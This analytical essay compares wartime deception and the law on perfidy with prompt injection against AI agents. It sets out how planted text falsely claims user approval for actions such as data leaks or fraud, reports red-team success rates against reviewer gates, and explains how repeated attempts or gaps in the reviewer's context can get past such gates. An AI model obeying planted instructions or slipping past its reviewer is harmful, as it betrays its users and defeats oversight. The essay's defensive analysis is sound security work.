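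*Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed* (Dejevsky, 2000) describes an internal US Air Force report that logged 58 accurate strikes, against the 744 NATO had confirmed. Air & Space Forces Magazine replies that the Serbs had removed most of their damaged vehicles before investigators arrived. The dispute is mainly about hits on real vehicles, but it shows how hard it is to measure a deception even after a war.

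Russia uses decoys on a much larger scale to exhaust Ukraine's air defences. Ukrinform, relaying an Associated Press investigation, describes a plan from late 2022 to launch armed drones together with dozens of decoys that look the same on radar, some of them stuffed with rags or foam. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) reports that Russia launched 5,131 drones that month, of which 3,065 were strike drones. The other 2,066, or 40%, were decoys, though a few carry small explosive charges.

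If the defenders fire at every drone, they waste about two shots in five. Learning to recognise the decoys and ignore them would save that ammunition, but it would also give Russia a reason to arm them. Russia has now armed one type, for whatever reason. Rushton (2026), in *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks*, reports that Ukrainian military intelligence describes the Gerbera-2 as an enlarged version of the cheap Gerbera decoy, with a 25-kilogram warhead. A rule to ignore anything that resembles a Gerbera might have been sensible in 2025 but would be dangerous now, because the enemy decides what belongs in that category.

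### Lawful tricks and unlawful ones

The law of war permits decoys. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, whose text is in the ICRC's *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (1977), lists them among lawful ruses, along with camouflage, mock operations and misinformation. The same article prohibits perfidy, which has three elements:

1. Someone leads an enemy to believe that the law entitles him to protection, or obliges him to give it.
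2. They intend to betray that belief.
3. They kill, injure or capture an enemy by doing so.

Other articles prohibit related abuses, some of which need not harm anyone.

| Act | Status under Additional Protocol I |
|---|---|
| Soldiers place a wooden rocket launcher in a field | Lawful ruse, Article 37(2) |
| A soldier pretends to surrender, then shoots the enemy who comes to capture him | Perfidy, Article 37(1) |
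| An army paints a red cross on an ammunition truck | Misuse of a protective emblem, Article 38 |
| Troops attack in the enemy's uniforms | Forbidden, Article 39(2) |
| An army moves civilians next to a command post to deter an attack | Use of human shields, Article 51(7) |

A wooden decoy launcher makes the enemy less sure which launchers are real, but a false surrender makes them less willing to accept real surrenders, which endangers soldiers who had no part in the trick.

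However, the ban on perfidy leaves gaps. The Serbian troops in civilian vehicles may have used the disguise only to avoid air strikes, not to kill, injure or capture an enemy. Article 37 would then not cover them. Article 44 separately requires fighters to distinguish themselves from civilians during an attack and while preparing for one. States also read the ban differently. The Protocol's definition includes capture, but the US Law of War Manual takes the view that deceiving enemies to capture them may be lawful, according to *Perfidy and ruses of war* from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre. *Toward Clarifying the Gap Between Prohibited Perfidy and Ruses* argues that the current law fails in its purpose of stopping people from eroding legal protections by invoking them in bad faith.

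### Keeping a category that people abuse

The Protocol prohibits armies from hiding weapons in ambulances, but it keeps protecting all other ambulances. It takes the same approach to human shields. Under Article 51(8), an attacker still has its duties towards civilians when the other side uses them as shields.

In May 1999, after NATO killed civilians at Korisa in Kosovo, American and NATO officials accused Yugoslavia's president of using refugees as human shields, according to DVIDS's *NATO, U.S. Claim Milosevic Uses Refugees as Human Shields*. Even if the accusation was true, NATO had to take precautions to protect the refugees and weigh the expected harm to them.

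A drawback of this approach is that shielding can work. An attacker who obeys the law may call off a strike, which lets the side that broke the law keep its command post. That side is punished later, if at all. But if civilians used as shields lost their protection, they would suffer for a crime committed against them.

The rules on medical aircraft show how checks can make a category harder to abuse. The side operating an aircraft can notify the enemy of its flight plan and means of identification, so the enemy doesn't have to rely only on a painted emblem. Over territory that the enemy controls, or where control is unclear, the enemy may order the aircraft to land for a prompt inspection. The aircraft may continue without delay if it passes, but the enemy may seize it if, for example, it carries intelligence equipment. A seized aircraft that was permanently assigned to medical work may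 only be used for that work afterwards.

A digital signature is a partial software equivalent of an emblem, but it is much harder to forge because producing a valid one requires a secret key. A gate could require the user's signature on instructions to make payments. However, a signature proves only which key someone used, not that the sender is honest or well informed. For example, a colleague's signed email may quote text that a stranger planted.

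CAPER, the gate that runs a command before judging it, also provides an equivalent of inspection, since it examines what a program does instead of trusting its name. Liability is harder to copy because armies usually know whom they are fighting, while the person who planted text on a web page may be anonymous and in another country. CCDCOE's *Scenario 15* considers whether cyber deceptions between two states at war violate the rules on perfidy and emblems, but those rules do not apply to an ordinary thief. A website that hosts software packages can punish abuse and stay open to others by removing a malicious package and suspending its publisher, but the publisher can often return under a new name.

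### Planted text

Prompt injection corrupts the context an agent uses to make decisions. An attacker can try to change what the agent believes about the world, for example by giving it a false address for Bob. The attacker can also try to change what the agent believes its user wants, for example by claiming in an email that the user has approved a transfer. That claim resembles perfidy because it falsely invokes an authority the agent is supposed to respect.

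If a separate reviewer checks the agent's actions, the planted text has to produce an action that the reviewer also accepts.

Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test this in July 2026. The testers wrote 72 scenarios containing text planted to make an agent do irreversible harm, such as leaking sensitive data, committing fraud or helping to steal a password. They ran each scenario ten times and did not show any of them to Anthropic beforehand. The number of successes for OpenAI's model can be calculated from the published percentages.

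| Agent and permission mode | Successful attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | None of 720 | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, no permission checks | – | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review mode | 42 of 720 | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Full Access mode | 137 of 720 | 19.03% |

The Claude models did very well, but this result is weak evidence of how well auto mode blocks attacks. Fewer than one attack in a thousand succeeded against them even without permission checks, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. The test is better evidence about Auto-review, which cut successful attacks on OpenAI's model by about 69%. These figures don't show that auto mode's reviewer would stop every attack on a more vulnerable agent.

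The comparison between companies has other limits. The testers optimised their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the attacks were new to every model in the table. A determined attacker would practise on the target model. The testers also used their own browser connection, which lacked the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI build into theirs. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

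Zero successes also do not prove that the risk is zero. If the 720 attempts were independent, a true success rate of 0.4% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. But ten runs of the same scenario provide less information than ten different scenarios. If attempts reliably succeeded in 4% of all similar scenarios, a sample of 72 scenarios would still include none of those about one time in twenty.

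Simon Willison, who proposed the two-model arrangement that CaMeL uses, asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He agreed that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every action, but doubted that any reviewer could stop an agent from running a malicious package that a project's instructions present as a routine step. He would rather limit the data and tools an agent can reach, so that a successful attack does less damage.

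### Gaps in lists and weaknesses in judges

If a denylist omits a program that can delete files, an attacker can exploit the gap every time until someone closes it. The list's owner can find the gap by reading the list, and can add an entry that closes it on every machine that installs the update. An attacker can read a public list too, so the owner has to find the gap first.

A judge's weaknesses are harder to find because no text records them all. They may also appear only some of the time. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

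1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a 5.83% chance of success per attempt, an attacker has a roughly even chance of succeeding within 12 attempts and a 95% chance within 50. A gate that stops 94% of attacks therefore offers little protection if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed. Limits on attempts help (Claude Code stops after three blocks in a row), but an attacker can spread the attempts over many users' agents.

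The average can also hide attacks that work reliably. The 42 successes against Auto-review could have come from 42 scenarios that each worked once, or from as few as five that worked almost every time. In the second case, attackers could exploit the weakness repeatedly, as they could a gap in a fixed list, but nobody could find it by reading the rules.

Because every copy of a model is the same, an attack that reliably fools one copy will probably fool the others in the same situation. Human reviewers differ, so a trick that works on one person may fail on the next, but this variation offers little protection when most of the testers in Anthropic's study approved a plainly dangerous command. Using models from two companies might help, but they can share some weaknesses. The attacks in the July test, developed on a Claude model, succeeded in 19% of attempts against OpenAI's model when it had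 no reviewer.

Fixing a judge is also less exact than fixing a list. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and told Anthropic which ones had got past auto mode's reviewer. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, and Apollo tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened reviewer caught about half of the attacks that the original had missed, but it missed about 2% of those that the original had caught.

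If the reviewer originally missed 120 of 1,000 attacks, those rates would leave 60 of the old misses and add about 18 new ones, for a total of 78. That is close to the overall improvement Anthropic reports, from a miss rate of 12% to 7%. A new denylist entry normally closes one gap without opening another, but it stops only what it lists. Repairing the judge had the advantage of also stopping attacks nobody had reported.

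A long denylist is probably the easier target for an attacker who has time to study the system, because one gap is enough and the attacker can keep using it. A short allowlist of single-function tools is much harder to get around, since it leaves few actions to misuse. A judge is more useful where the allowed actions are too varied for such a list, but its record against known attacks is a poor guide to how well it will do against someone searching for new ones.

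### Showing the judge less

One defence is to limit what the reviewer reads. Auto mode's reviewer never receives tool results, so an attacker who plants text in them cannot present the reviewer with an argument directly. The attacker can still influence the reviewer indirectly, but only through the details of the actions that the planted text leads the agent to propose.

The drawback is that the reviewer loses context, which contributed to its mistakes in the tests by Ji and colleagues even though nobody was attacking it. An adversary can exploit this by choosing an action whose danger depends on something the reviewer never sees.

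Anthropic strengthened the reviewer against Apollo's attacks mainly by giving it more context. The additions included facts that the software looks up itself, such as whether a repository is public. A stranger cannot change those facts by planting a sentence in an email. Designers should therefore decide what to show a reviewer based more on who could have written the material than on how much of it there is.

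Anthropic also uses a separate detector to scan web pages, files and tool results for attempts to take over the agent. The reviewer is not shown this untrusted material. If the detector finds an attempt, it adds a warning to what the agent reads. The detector cannot approve actions, so an attacker who fools it avoids the warning but gains no new permission.

Trusted facts are not always available. When an agent asks to pay a supplier at a new account number, the invoice would not help the reviewer if an attacker forged it. The company's register of suppliers would settle whether the account is genuine, as long as neither the attacker nor the agent can edit it.
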